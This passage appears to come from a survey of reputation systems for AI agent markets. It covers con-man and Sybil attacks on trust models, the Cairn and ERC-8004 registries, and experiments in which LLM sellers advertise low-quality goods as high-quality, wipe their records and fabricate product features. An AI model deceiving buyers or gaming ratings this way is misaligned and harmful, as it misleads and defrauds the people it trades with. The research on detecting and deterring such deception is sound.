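Basic Trunits was Kerr and Cohen's own design. The market operator locks up some of a seller's trust units during each sale, and locks up more for larger sales. The seller earns extra units after an honest sale and loses the locked units after a dishonest one. But a seller whose business isn't growing doesn't need the extra units. If it needs 100 units for its normal sales and has collected 150, it can lose 50 by cheating without turning away any customers.

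The experiments also revealed an attack that Kerr and Cohen call *proliferation*, in which a seller floods the market with offers to gain an unfair share of sales. For example, if ten accounts with equal scores offer the same forecast and one seller runs nine of them, a buyer who picks at random has a 90% chance of choosing that seller. In a related tactic, *countermeasures*, a seller uses large numbers of offers to interfere with the trust system.

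Unpunished cheating is very profitable in this market because supplying a product costs 75% of its price. A seller earns $25 from an honest $100 sale and $100 from a dishonest one. Kerr and Cohen's attackers could cheat successfully without knowing which reputation system the market used, or even what kind, so keeping a formula secret would not have stopped them. Cheating may be easier in this market than in others because two thirds of the sellers are dishonest to some degree. Kerr and Cohen reply that successful cheating attracts more cheats, and that a system meant to protect buyers from cheating shouldn't fail when there is a lot of it.

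### The con-man

A seller can also defeat some systems by cheating at regular intervals. In *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, Salehi-Abari and White simulated a "con-man" that behaves well a fixed number of times, cheats once, and repeats the cycle. They tested it on the parts of REGRET, FIRE, and Yu and Singh's model that handle direct experience.

Yu and Singh's trust values run from −1 to 1 and start at 0. With the settings in the test, the rules for a positive trust value are:

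after a good sale: new trust = trust + 0.05 × (1 − trust)

after a bad sale: new trust = (trust − 0.5) / (1 − the smaller of trust and 0.5)

Similar rules apply below zero. A con-man that cheats after every 20 good sales gains trust with each cycle, even though the penalty of 0.5 is ten times the reward of 0.05. Its trust reaches 0.64 before it first cheats and drops to 0.28 afterwards, then reaches 0.74 before it cheats again and drops to 0.49.

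Once trust is above 0.5, cheating doubles the gap between trust and 1, but 20 good sales then shrink that gap by 64%. The con-man should therefore gain more trust than it loses if it makes 14 or more good sales per cycle. In the simulations, it ended up trusted when it cheated after every 20, 30 or 40 good sales, but not after every 5 or 10.

REGRET's trust value settled at 0.66 for a con-man who made five good sales for every bad one, and at 0.90 for one who made 20. These values almost exactly match the con-man's average rating, counting a good sale as 1 and a bad one as −1: (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 and (20 − 1)/21 = 0.90. So REGRET estimated the con-man's average behaviour correctly. The average is misleading only if the bad sales matter more than the good ones, for example if the con-man sells 20 forecasts for a cent each and then takes $100 for a worthless one. Salehi-Abari and White have such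 high-risk deals in mind, but their simulation gives every interaction the same weight.

Their repair to Yu and Singh's model changes the reward and the penalty after each bad sale:

new reward = reward × (1 − penalty)

new penalty = penalty + 0.37 × |trust| × (1 − penalty)

Good sales gradually restore the reward to 0.05, but more slowly when the penalty is high. The table shows a con-man that cheats after every 20 good sales. The repaired values assume that the model adjusts the reward and the penalty before it updates trust.

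| Cycle | Original: before cheating | Original: after cheating | Repaired: before cheating | Repaired: after cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.65 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.19 | −0.73 |

With the repaired model, the buyer eventually distrusted the con-man at every cycle length tested, including 40 good sales per bad one. However, the model's formulas never lower the penalty once it has risen. An honest forecaster that makes one bad mistake in every 21 forecasts would get the same scores as the con-man in the table. The repair also makes whitewashing more attractive, since a new name would raise the con-man's trust from −0.73 to 0 and restore the original reward and penalty. The simulation couldn't show either problem because it had only one buyer and one con-man, who kept the same name for all 400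 interactions.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) later proved that a cheat can always find a cycle length that indefinitely exploits FIRE, REGRET, Yu and Singh's model and probabilistic models. They also proved that no single cycle length works forever against another model, AER, because regaining a given level of trust takes more good behaviour each time. This leaves open whether a cheat could succeed by making each cycle longer than the last.

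Salehi-Abari and White built the DART testbed so that researchers could run such attacks on any trust model. It treats every interaction as either cooperation or cheating. Agents can meet directly, introduce one another and pass on reports, so groups as well as individuals can attack. In one such attack, "enticer" agents always deal honestly with the victim but recommend partners that cheat it, much like the attack that worked best against EigenTrust.

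### Cairn: a shared record for today's agents

The same attacks matter for current systems. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform where AI agents look up a data source, tool or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. An add-on for the coding agent Claude Code can automate this rating by sending each tool call and part of the result to a small language model, which writes the rating.

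Cairn uses a beta score in which old ratings lose half their weight every three days. Each rating runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight, normally 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection without use. Cairn then adjusts the score for how much evidence remains:

confidence = remaining weight of ratings / (remaining weight of ratings + 3)

final score = confidence × beta score + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

The table shows a tool that receives eight perfect ratings and two ratings of 0, all at full weight, and then no more.

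| Days since the ratings | Beta score | Confidence | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

After nine days, the tool's confidence is below 0.3, and Cairn no longer recommends it. One bad rating of a new tool lowers its score only from 0.5 to 0.46, so a single false complaint does little harm. But bad records fade as fast as good ones, so the score of a tool with two good ratings and eight bad ones would rise from 0.31 to 0.47 in nine days without the tool doing anything. Cairn wouldn't recommend it, but an agent that looked it up directly would find a score close to a new tool's 0.5. A dishonest tool may therefore be able to wait out its bad record instead of returning under a new name.

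Chard and colleagues simulated agents that choose a peer, use it and rate it. They adjusted scores for limited evidence slightly more strongly than the formula above does, and averaged the results over 100 runs. When raters were honest and agents sometimes made mistakes, the final scores differed from the agents' true success rates by only 0.017 on average.

Colluders gave good answers and perfect ratings only to one another, and rated everyone else 0. When agents chose peers at random, Cairn detected the colluders as long as they were a minority, but detection dropped sharply beyond that. Bad-mouthing agents, who rated everyone 0, caused almost no false alarms about honest agents while they were a minority, but made nearly all honest agents look bad once the two sides were about equal in number. These thresholds offer little protection if one party can easily create many raters, and Chard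 and colleagues acknowledge that such Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, so its resistance depends partly on how hard it is to get many keys.

"Camouflage" agents gave correct answers for a while and then only wrong ones, a simple form of build-up and cheat. Cairn caught 95% of them during the simulated period and the rest when the researchers ran the simulation for longer. As the evidence against a caught agent faded, other agents started using it again, and Cairn had to catch it again. Unlike the con-man, these agents never went back to good behaviour on purpose, so the test doesn't show how Cairn would handle an agent that regularly switches between good behaviour and cheating.

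The simulation also supports Jelenc and colleagues' point about decision rules. Chard and colleagues measured how well Cairn identified agents that always gave wrong answers, using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose peers at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to score. It fell to 0.07 when they used only peers with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2. This filter stopped agents from using suspicious peers, so they gathered no new evidence against those peers. The agents may still have been protected, because a peer that nobody uses can't harm anyone. But applied strictly, the filter would exclude every newcomer, since an unrated agent has a confidence of 0.

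Cairn's live records show another way warnings can fail to reach buyers. The researchers took 894 tasks from the records and checked whether Cairn's search, given only a task's description, could find the tool or data source the agent had used. The right one was among the first five results 65% of the time. For tools and sources with mostly bad ratings, the figure was only 34%, because descriptions of failures resemble the task less closely than descriptions of successes. An agent searching for a forecasting tool may therefore miss complaints about a bad one, and it can't assume that a tool missing from the results is safe.

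In a field study on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, Chard and colleagues had a language model rate about three comments from each of 5,000 agents. The agents' average ratings were almost unrelated to their "karma", the platform's own popularity score (correlation 0.02). Before Cairn's adjustment, about 73% of agents averaged above 0.65 and 10% below 0.35. Three ratings at half weight can move a final score at most 0.07 from 0.5, so Cairn's scores for these agents would all lie between 0.43 and 0.57.

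A second language model rated 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed with the first (correlation 0.85), though less so on comments of middling quality. Nobody knew which agents were trustworthy, so this agreement shows only that the ratings are fairly consistent, and both models could have made the same mistakes.

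## Experiments with language-model agents

Experiments with language-model sellers can test whether an agent would choose to cheat, which scripted sellers can't show because their cheating is programmed. The researcher sets the payoffs and writes the instructions, and the model chooses what to tell buyers. These experiments can also test whether ratings alone prevent cheating and, when they don't, what helps.

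### A market in which lying pays

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market where ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o controls all twenty agents. In each round, a seller chooses how many goods to make, whether each is high or low quality, and which quality to advertise. The platform sets the price based on the advertised quality. Buyers see the claim, the price and the seller's thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, and learn the true quality only after they pay.

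A high-quality good costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality good costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4.

| True quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |
| High | Low | −$1 | $9 |

Deception earns a seller the most per sale, and it also allows more sales because low-quality goods cost less to produce. A seller can spend $18 on production each round, enough for four high-quality goods or nine low-quality ones. Selling the four honestly would earn $16, while selling the nine deceptively would earn $54.

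New ratings stay hidden for a set number of rounds, so every seller starts without a record, and other buyers don't immediately see a cheated buyer's complaint. From a certain round onward, a seller can also erase its record and start again.

Lei and colleagues tested five weaknesses adapted from Kerr and Cohen's attacks. In every round, they asked each seller one question about each weakness and offered one exploitative and one honest answer. They kept the questions out of the sellers' memories so that the questions wouldn't affect later trading.

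| Weakness | Exploitative answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Sell low quality in the final round | 100% |
| Re-entry | Drop a name that has many bad reviews | 63% |
| Initial window | Sell low quality while buyers can't see any history | 43% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to build a high score quickly | 23% |
| Reputation lag | Act dishonestly before the ratings appear | 16% |

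These answers are weak evidence of what sellers would do. The re-entry question was worded as if every seller had many bad reviews because of its own fraud, even if it had always been honest. The value-imbalance question was about cutting prices, which sellers in this market can't do. The question that produced the 100% had sellers imagine that the market was about to close and delete their reputations, so it is weak support for Lei and colleagues' interpretation that every seller plans to cheat at the end.

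The sellers' actions are more informative. In each run, they wiped their records about 11 times in 100 decisions. In one set of runs, 26% of the goods they listed were low-quality but advertised as high-quality. The share was 13% in another set, which Lei and colleagues used to evaluate warrants. Both sets were of markets with only ratings, so the amount of cheating seems to depend heavily on the details of the set-up or on chance.

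Both shares are far below 100%, the share expected of a seller that cared only about profit and knew that ratings didn't affect sales. Buyers had so much money that they bought every good on sale, whatever the seller's rating. But the sellers' instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers, so the experiment shows how GPT-4o behaves when it believes that ratings may matter. It can't show whether buyers who act on ratings would keep sellers honest, because these buyers didn't turn anyone away.

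### Adding a warrant

In a second version of the market, a seller can back a claim with a *warrant*, a deposit of $8 for a claim of high quality or $2 for a claim of low quality. After a purchase, the buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim, and receives the deposit if the challenge shows that the claim is false. A seller caught falsely claiming high quality then loses $2 instead of earning $6, and the buyer gains $3 instead of losing $4.

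If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, the seller's expected profit from it is 6 − 8p dollars. This is less than the $4 profit from an honest high-quality sale when p is above one quarter. The stakes in Gatta and colleagues' model work partly by protecting a seller's future income, but this deposit is large enough to deter cheating even in the last round.

The table shows averages over five runs.

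| | Ratings alone | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | 357 | 462 |
| Deceptive sales | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The deceptive share of sales fell from 13% to 3%, but most of the extra $709 that buyers gained came from additional honest high-quality sales. These added about $594, while the drop in deceptive sales added $127 and a slight fall in honest low-quality sales subtracted $12. Sellers used about 64% of their production budgets with ratings alone and 92% with warrants. Buyers bought everything on offer in both versions, so the difference must have come from the sellers. This doesn't support Lei and colleagues' suggestion that buyers responded to warrants as a sign of credibility.

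The reported profits also imply that no seller lost a deposit, since the 14 deceptive sales earned $84, the full $6 each. Those sales must have carried no warrant or gone unchallenged. The sellers' instructions described the penalty and gave a worked example, so the warning alone may have been enough to change their behaviour. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether buyers would reliably challenge false claims.

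A warrant must also cover a claim that someone can check. In the simulation, every challenge reveals the truth. A forecaster in the orchard's market could warrant that its forecast uses a sensor in the valley, if an inspector could confirm that, but it couldn't sensibly warrant that tonight's forecast will be right.

Lei and colleagues then posted messages to the sellers about higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. With ratings alone, sellers made 7 to 10 deceptive sales per run under each kind of pressure. With warrants, they made none under fee pressure, 1 under debt pressure and 8 in the price war, where the difference from ratings alone was negligible. Sellers under pressure cheated much less than those in the main comparison, who made 46 deceptive sales with ratings alone. However, sellers in the pressure runs could also message each other, so the two sets of runs differ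 in more than the pressure. The pressure also existed only in the messages, since the platform kept prices fixed even when a message announced a price war.

The warrant design comes from an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues (2025), in which language-model sellers faced human buyers. According to Lei and colleagues' summary, those sellers also advertised deceptively when only ratings restrained them, and warrants reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits. The effect was in the same direction in both experiments, although one had human buyers and the other had software buyers. Because both used language models as sellers, this doesn't show that such models behave like human sellers.

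### A penalty based on complaints

Buyers in TruthMarketTwin learn the true quality as soon as they have paid, but buyers of what economists call *credence goods*, such as a repair that may not have been necessary, never learn it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), by Erlei and Meub, simulates language-model agents in markets for such expert services, with reputation but without warrants. A platform has a similar problem when it can't verify what sellers claim and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken.

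Yang and colleagues, whose welfare measure and threshold-riding cheat were described earlier, designed a penalty for that situation. They first measured how often language models invent product features. They took products from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, showed a model some of a product's true attributes along with rivals' listings, and asked it to write a listing. They counted any claim that the product's full record didn't support as a fabrication. Under competitive pressure, the four models fabricated claims in 63% to 80% of listings, even when told to include only true attributes.

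One version of that pressure told the model that its "ONLY objective is to beat competitors on attractiveness". Another ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily take to mean the honesty instruction. The result shows that models told both to be honest and to win often put winning first. That is relevant to real markets, where owners will want sales, but it doesn't show how often the models would lie without that pressure.

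Yang and colleagues also tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, and fabrication ranged from 43% to 93%. The only wording that helped much was a warning that false claims lead to complaints and a lower reputation. With this warning, fabrication under the pressure to win fell to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at 72% for Llama 3.3 70B and 81% for Gemma 3 27B.

Inventing features helps sellers when buyers have no information beyond the listings. When the same four models acted as buyers and chose between an honest listing and one with invented features, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the false listing at least 95% of the time. The buyers saw only attributes and prices, so they had no way to tell which listing was false.

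#### How the penalty works

The penalty, called CARP, lowers a seller's reputation after each round by:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the share of the seller's buyers who complained. Only complaints above the *deadband*, τ, count. As in the earlier example, τ is about 7.5%, and honest sellers normally pay nothing because only about 5% of their buyers complain.

The seller's reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1, and the platform displays it as zero to five stars. With λ at about 3.6, the factor 1 + λr rises from 1 for a seller with no reputation to 4.6 for a seller with a perfect one. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so fewer of its victims complain. The factor compensates by giving each excess complaint more weight. The parameter c sets the overall strength of the penalty.

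In each round, reputation also recovers a fixed share of its distance from 1. Suppose that share is 10%, c is 0.5, and two sellers each have a reputation of 0.8, or four stars.

| | Honest seller | Lying seller |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate, D | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Excess over the deadband | 0 | 0.175 |
| Factor 1 + λr | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.34 |
| Recovery | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| New reputation | 0.82 | 0.48 |

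The liar drops to 2.4 stars in one round. With the same complaint rate but a starting reputation of 0.2, its penalty would be only 0.15. Without the deadband, false complaints alone would lower the honest seller's reputation by 0.097, nearly five times what it recovers.

Yang and colleagues compared CARP with five other penalties and with no penalty, in markets of 30 sellers over five rounds. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP. They kept 89% under CARP without its deadband, 91% under a flat penalty, and 96% under a beta score and two methods that track changes in complaint rates. Welfare, which counted both misled buyers and honest sellers' losses, was also highest under CARP with each of the four models.

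#### What the design assumes

The platform can use the sellers with the fewest complaints to estimate the rate of mistaken complaints, as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. That condition is doubtful in a market full of models that fabricate as often as these four. The platform could use an even smaller group of sellers with few complaints, but it would need some idea of how many sellers lie.

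λ can't be estimated from complaints, because it isn't known which buyers a seller misled. Yang and colleagues instead calculate λ from an assumed curve for how much buyers believe highly rated sellers and an assumed rate at which that belief reduces complaints. They leave estimating the curve and the rate from audits to future work.

The design also has a gap under these assumptions. By the same figures, the victims of a seller with no reputation are 4.6 times as likely to complain as the victims of a top-rated one. Even if every victim of the seller with no reputation complained, only about 22% of the top-rated seller's victims would. A top-rated seller could then mislead 15% of its buyers without penalty, because its complaint rate would be 0.22 × 15% + 0.05 × 85%, or about 7.5%. The higher factor for trusted sellers doesn't help, since it multiplies an excess of zero. Yang and colleagues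 put the harm from a perfectly calculating cheat at only 2.3%, but their formula uses a detection rate that doesn't fall as reputation rises.

The language models tested couldn't exploit the deadband so precisely. When told to stay just below the tolerated complaint rate, without being given the number, they overshot it and lost their reputations. They misled between 24% and 35% of buyers both before and after their ratings fell. An owner could do better with a few lines of ordinary code that adjust the number of false claims in response to the latest change in reputation.

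### The penalty or the reminder?

CARP can protect buyers even if a seller keeps lying, because fewer buyers choose a low-rated seller. Yang and colleagues also wanted to know whether losing sales would make sellers more honest. They added a reminder called SPARC, which software inserts into a seller's prompt after the seller's reputation falls. The reminder states that the seller's reputation and sales fell, attributes the drop to the last change the seller made to its listing, and tells the seller to undo that change. A version with memory keeps repeating the lesson after the reputation recovers, but neither version mentions honesty.

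They ran four versions of the market with each model:

| Version | Reputation penalty | Note in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, so lying is free | None |
| B | None, so lying is free | Placebo |
| C | CARP | Placebo |
| D | CARP | SPARC |

The placebo was about as long as the SPARC note and appeared in the same rounds, but only asked the seller to review the wording and organisation of its listing. It made almost no difference to fabrication. More surprisingly, the penalty by itself also had little effect. Sellers in version C could see their reputations and sales fall, but they lied about as much as those in version B. Only version D, in which sellers had memory, changed their behaviour. Fabrication was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than in version B for the two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower for the two closed ones.

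Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, because they lied when lying had no penalty and stopped when it reduced their sales. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because no version gave the SPARC note to a seller that had suffered no penalty. The note includes the instruction "Reverse that specific change this round", and a model might follow it whether or not its sales had fallen. The placebo doesn't rule this out, because it controls only for the effect of receiving a note.

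Another comparison shows that timing and wording matter. Fabrication stayed near 50% when the prompt explained in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, but it fell to between 6% and 31% with SPARC, which gives a specific note after a loss.

The result is also hard to apply in practice because the platform controls the penalty, but SPARC runs inside the seller's own software. A platform could send the same text as a notice whenever it lowers a rating, but an owner who profits from false claims could filter it out. If the owner does, the near-zero effect in version C is a better estimate of how much a penalty would change that seller's honesty.

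### Cooperation without a market

Other experiments leave out products and prices and test whether reputation helps agents cooperate. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested a system called RepuNet on groups of 20 agents, all running GPT-4o mini. After each meeting, an agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation, assigns a score from −1 to 1 without using a formula, and decides whether to stay in contact. It also assesses its own reputation and can gossip about others.

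The agents played three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In the second game, agents decide whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor hands money to a trustee, the money doubles, and the trustee can return the agreed share or keep more. The table shows the average cooperation rates over the last five rounds of five runs.

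| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The prompts for the Prisoner's Dilemma described ten of the agents as altruistic and ten as self-interested, so the 9% cooperation rate without RepuNet means that most of the altruists had stopped cooperating too. RepuNet also raised cooperation with two other models, from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

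Gossip added little, perhaps partly because agents rarely used it to warn each other about bad partners. Ren and colleagues analysed the gossip in the energy-saving game and found that about 90% of it was positive. A reputation system that relies on agents to volunteer complaints might have the same problem as eBay, where polite buyers were reluctant to leave negative feedback.

Besides changing what information agents have, RepuNet repeatedly asks them to judge others, consider how others see them, and choose whom to keep dealing with. Any of these prompts could remind a model that it is expected to cooperate. Ren and colleagues had no placebo like the one in Yang's experiment, such as equally frequent questions about something unrelated to reputation. Their agents also weren't trying to manipulate the system, so the test provides little evidence about how well it resists scams.

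#### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, used no altruistic agents and told every agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. Their main test is a donation game with nine agents and 36 rounds. In each round, a donor can pay 1 to give a recipient 5. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor. Afterwards, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

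Whether a donor benefits from giving depends on whether the agents know when the game will end. If everyone knows which round is the last, the last donor gains nothing by giving. The donor before it then has no reason to protect its reputation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If there is no known end, agents can agree to help only those who have never refused to give. A donor then gives up 1 now and receives 5 when it is next a recipient, so it can benefit from giving if its discount factor is at least 1/5, and the test used 0.99.

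The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No fixed end, no gossip | No fixed end, with gossip | Fixed end, with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
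| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip made cooperation possible for all eight models, but six stopped cooperating when the prompt stated a last round. Both versions ended after 36 rounds, so only the prompt's description of the ending differed. This partly answers the earlier question of whether language-model agents take the future into account. Most of these models did, but a single line in the prompt could reverse their behaviour. An owner who tells an agent that it will shut down after the frost season might make it a less reliable trading partner.

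Qwen3's average cooperation rate of 69% has a standard error of 24 points, about the maximum possible for five runs with that average. Individual runs must therefore have ended with either nearly everyone giving or nearly no one giving. Both outcomes are possible in theory, because if nobody else responds to gossip, no single agent gains by responding to it. An operator would care more about how often a market collapses than about its average cooperation rate.

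Zhu and colleagues also added attackers. When one agent always refused to give, the others gradually stopped giving to it. In another test, two attackers refused to give, praised each other and criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because the regular agents compared the gossip with their own experience. The attackers couldn't create new identities, so the tests don't cover whitewashing or Sybil attacks.

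The form of the message also affected cooperation. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 and had no agreed meaning for either, cooperation dropped sharply. Even with fixed meanings, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. For language-model agents, a written review may therefore encourage cooperation more than a thumbs-up, because it also shows readers what behaviour the writer expects.

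#### An agent trained to protect its reputation

The agents in these experiments rely on what their language models learned in training. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) used no language models and instead trained a single agent to play a donation game against opponents that follow fixed rules. The agent learns to predict how its opponents donate and rate others, then calculates how a small change in its own donations or ratings would eventually affect its income. In the main test, it earned 99% of what it would have earned under full cooperation, while agents trained with standard learning methods ended up giving almost nothing.

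The trained agent used its ratings strategically. For example, it raised the standing of a partner, which became more generous as a result. When agents never met the same partner twice, the trained agent's income fell to 79% of the reference and it gave everyone the same rating, so its ratings contained no information. This supports Jurca and Faltings' point that raters may need a separate reason to report honestly, even when they have learned to behave well as traders.

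### Few runs, old models and familiar games

Lei, Ren and Zhu each ran every setting only five times. Five runs are enough to detect a large effect, such as the fall from 46 to 14 deceptive sales when Lei and colleagues introduced warrants (standard deviations of about 22 and 9). They are too few to interpret the difference between 10 and 8 deceptive sales in the price war. Adding more agents to a run wouldn't solve the problem, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices and mistakes. None of these experiments included the wide range of models that a real market probably would.

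The models are also old. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and firms can now use much more capable models as agents. In Zhu's experiments, the reasoning models followed the incentives closely, while GPT-4o mini kept giving even when it had nothing to gain. If newer models behave more like the reasoning models, the restraint GPT-4o showed in TruthMarketTwin could disappear in a market where ratings don't affect sales. Such models might also respond better to a well-designed penalty, even one without a reminder. Both predictions still need to be tested.

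The markets are also simpler than real ones. TruthMarketTwin fixes prices, and Zhu's games assign each agent a partner. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which Microsoft built partly to study manipulation and bias, is an open-source environment in which language-model agents for consumers and businesses search for each other, ask questions, negotiate and pay. A researcher could add a reputation system to it and test whether the system still helps when a seller can also persuade buyers in conversation.

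A harder problem is that the training text of language models probably includes explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, research on eBay, and many stories in which a cheat loses everyone's trust. A model may behave well because the situation resembles those in its training text, without working out what its reputation is worth in its current market.

TruthMarketTwin shows hints of this. Ratings never affected sales, so sellers had as much reason to cheat in the first round as in the last. Yet when ratings were the only restraint, the sellers' written reasoning turned to deception mainly in rounds 8 to 10, as in the familiar account of sellers who cheat before they leave. But the sellers didn't know that ratings had no effect, so they may also have been reasoning sensibly from their instructions.

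Zhu and colleagues found some evidence that models do more than repeat a story about trust. When they lowered the discount factor, most models cooperated less, especially the reasoning models. Repeating a story about trust wouldn't explain that change, although the models may have learned how the discount factor affects cooperation from game-theory textbooks.

A stronger test would use a market that departs from the familiar story, so that a good rating does not bring more sales. For example, the prompt could state that buyers see every seller's rating but software assigns their purchases at random. A seller that follows its incentives should stop paying to protect its rating, while one that follows the story would keep paying. The researcher could then let buyers choose again and check whether a seller that stopped paying starts again.

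## What live agent registries record

Live agent registries show who actually rates whom, whereas experiments with language models show how agents respond to payoffs chosen by a researcher. However, nobody knows the true quality of the agents in a live registry. ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent registries, offers a large set of these records because every rating is public.

### How ERC-8004 works

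The standard defines three smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Each blockchain has its own copies, so an agent's ratings on one chain don't appear on another.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number in the form of a transferable token. The token can point to a registration file, stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and lists its services. An owner can register an agent without a file and add one later. Ratings are attached to the agent's number, so whoever buys the token also gets the agent's record, which makes reputation easy to trade.

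The *Reputation Registry* stores feedback. The orchard's agent might rate a forecaster by posting the number 9,250 with two decimal places, which means 92.5, along with the tags "accuracy" and "frost" and a link to a file with details such as proof of payment. The agent can later revoke the rating, which flags it but doesn't delete it. Anyone can attach a reply, for example to show that the seller gave a refund. The contract bans an agent's owner and authorized operators from rating that agent, but any other account can rate it, even without having bought anything.

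The *Validation Registry* is meant to hold the results of independent checks, such as a validator rerunning a job to see whether it gets the same answer.

Earlier drafts had stricter rules for feedback. In the first draft, by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent had to authorize each client before the client could rate it. A later draft kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. In the discussion thread by De Rossi and colleagues, participants objected that authorization discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil identities, since an owner can authorize its own fake clients. The *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* describes the January 2026 version as accepting signed numbers with decimals instead of a fixed score. The deployed contract requires no authorization, so a cheated buyer can complain without the seller's permission, and a rival who never bought anything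 can also leave a bad rating.

The contract can return the mean of an agent's ratings, but the caller must list the raters to include. Buyers and outside services choose those raters and do any more complex scoring.

### Many registrations, few services

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum and two blockchains with lower fees, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

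| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

The paper's abstract calls the listed services "live", but Xiong and colleagues checked only that the file named a service, not that the service worked. The share of working agents is probably lower. In ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a data provider reports that it contacted 2,520 agent hosts on 2 December 2026 and only 369 responded successfully.

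Many registrations came from automated batches. A single description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", covers 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum appeared within 7.7 hours and belonged to 394 wallets. Only 72 had a file that Liu could retrieve and read. These agents later received 980 ratings, 65.8% of them from one address.

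Batch registration can be honest. The platform Nookplot, for example, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are for hire.

### Ratings on different scales

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an agent's mean rating must meet before buyers can rely on it. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few attackers must not be able to move the mean at will, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it can earn. They found that the mean of all of an agent's ratings met none of these conditions.

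The lack of a common scale is partly deliberate, because the standard lets raters post any kind of measurement. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 were revenue figures. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* explains that smart contracts can't easily add up an agent's payments, so companies that process the payments can post the total as feedback. If a forecaster has ratings of 90 and 80 and a revenue figure of $1,600, averaging all three values gives 590.

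Values inside the usual range can mislead too. The tag "miner-vouch" appears on 957 records, all with a value of 1, which apparently means "yes". Averaging one of these endorsements with a rating of 90 would lower an agent's score to 45.5.

Buyers can ask for the mean rating for a single tag, but raters don't always use a tag in the same way. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, so some raters seem to have used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale.

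### How one rating can move a mean

The deployed contract accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. An attacker can therefore move the mean to any realistic target with one rating. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and the attacker wants a mean of t, the necessary rating is:

rating = (n + 1) × t − n × m

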